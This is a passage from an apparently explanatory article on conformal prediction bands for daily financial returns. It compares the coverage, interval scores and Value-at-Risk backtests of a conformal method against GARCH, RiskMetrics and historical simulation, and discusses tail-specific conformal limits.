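| GARCH with extreme value theory | 94.8% | 4.53 | 6.01 | 34 | 94.5% | 80.0% |
| RiskMetrics (EWMA, normal) | 94.3% | 4.48 | 6.40 | 57 | 85.5% | 85.5% |
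| Historical simulation | 93.2% | 5.07 | 8.67 | 50 | 65.5% | 69.1% |
| Machine learning model alone | 83.8% | 3.16 | 9.72 | 120 | 38.2% | 54.5% |

On average, the conformal step brought coverage close to the target. The machine learning model alone covered only 83.8 percent of S&P 500 returns, and TCP raised this to 95.2 percent. Across the thirteen series, TCP's coverage missed the target by an average of 0.34 percentage points, compared with 0.55 for GARCH with Student-t errors and 1.47 for RiskMetrics. A closely related conformal method that can also narrow the band did slightly better, at 0.33.

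The interval scores give nearly the opposite ranking. Aich and colleagues compared TCP with four volatility models on each series: the Student-t GARCH, filtered historical simulation, GARCH with extreme value theory, and RiskMetrics. Of the 52 comparisons, 42 significantly favoured the volatility model, ten showed no significant difference, and none favoured TCP. The tests used the 5 percent level with no adjustment for their number, but we would expect only two or three significant results if the methods were equally good.

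RiskMetrics assumes normal returns, and its coverage was further from the target than TCP's, but it scored significantly better than TCP on 11 of the 13 series. RiskMetrics uses an EWMA, so its band widens the day after a large return, whereas the amount TCP adds to its band depends on errors over the last 60 days. On the S&P 500, TCP's bands were on average 16 percent wider than RiskMetrics's, but returns that fell outside them added almost as much to the score. For these markets, following changes in volatility mattered more than getting the shape of the distribution right.

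The comparison is weaker evidence against conformal prediction itself. TCP corrects a machine learning model trained on fewer than 200 returns, and the comparison does not include a conformal correction of a GARCH forecast. Such a correction would combine the better volatility forecast with protection against assuming the wrong distribution shape.

### The pandemic and the lower edge

From February to April 2020, when the Covid pandemic reached Europe and America, the TCP bands missed 11 of 55 S&P 500 returns, and the Student-t GARCH bands missed three, about the number expected. For gold, TCP missed seven and GARCH missed 16. Adaptive conformal bands covered 90.9 percent of returns in both markets but were often wider. Fifty-five dates from one crisis are too few to show which method is safest.

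TCP's misses on the S&P 500 were also mostly below the band. The total of 69 was close to the 72 expected, but 49 were below and only 20 above. The Student-t GARCH was even more lopsided, with 56 below and 17 above, as expected when a symmetric distribution is applied to skewed returns. Filtered historical simulation had 36 below and 41 above.

Aich and colleagues then tested the lower edge on all thirteen series with Kupiec's test, Christoffersen's joint test and the dynamic quantile test. Filtered historical simulation passed all three tests on twelve series, GARCH with extreme value theory on eleven, the Student-t GARCH on seven, RiskMetrics on three and TCP on one. Extreme value theory added little to filtered historical simulation because about 12 of 500 past returns lie beyond the 2.5 percent limit. The theory should help more at 1 percent or below. For a daily band on a share index,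 filtered historical simulation looks like the best default.

Aich and colleagues give several warnings about their data. They could not check how the returns were calculated, because the file came without the original prices or the program that produced it. All thirteen series share the same dates, although cryptocurrencies trade every day. The variance of Bitcoin's returns was 15.4 squared percentage points after a one-day gap and 33.5 after a three-day gap, so some of its "daily" returns probably cover a whole weekend. They also used only one machine learning model, one random seed and one step size for the adaptive method. To avoid infinite bands, they kept that method's working miss rate between 0.01 and 30 percent, so its long-run guarantee no longer applies. Small numerical differences in fitting GARCH could change some test results close to the 5 percent threshold.

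### A separate guarantee for each tail

A conformal band with a single miss rate can put most of its misses on one side. In *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees*, Cuonzo and Deliu (2026) build the lower and upper limits separately, each from its own errors and with its own target miss rate. An investor who fears losses could allow misses below the band on 1 percent of days and above it on 4 percent. If the data are exchangeable, each limit has its own guarantee. If they are not, the forecaster runs the adaptive rule once for each limit, so a miss below the band moves only the lower limit, and each side meets its target miss rate in the long run.

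Cuonzo and Deliu tested separate upper and lower limits on simulated series of 3,000 observations, with a 90 percent coverage target. When the data were skewed towards low values, standard conformal bands had about the right total coverage, but outcomes fell below them too often and above them too rarely. Separate limits corrected this but made the bands slightly wider. The correction also depended on how errors were scored. When Cuonzo and Deliu counted every error inside the predicted limit as zero, as TCP does, the upper limit was so high that practically no outcome exceeded it. Keeping the sign and size of these errors let the limit move inwards.

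Their theorem for exchangeable data allows such a 90 percent band to cover up to about 95 percent, which they describe as a possible loss of efficiency. That seems too pessimistic, because an outcome can't be both below the lower limit and above the upper one unless the limits cross, so the two miss rates add up to the total miss rate. If each is close to 5 percent, coverage is close to 90 percent.

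Separate limits need more data because each involves estimating a rarer event. Aich and colleagues built a one-sided lower limit from 60 past errors. The lowest miss rate such a limit can guarantee is 1/61, or 1.6 percent, so it could not provide a 1 percent VaR. At 1.6 percent, the limit passed Kupiec's and Christoffersen's tests on all thirteen series but passed the dynamic quantile test on only two. Its misses were about as frequent as they should be, but the timing of many was predictable.
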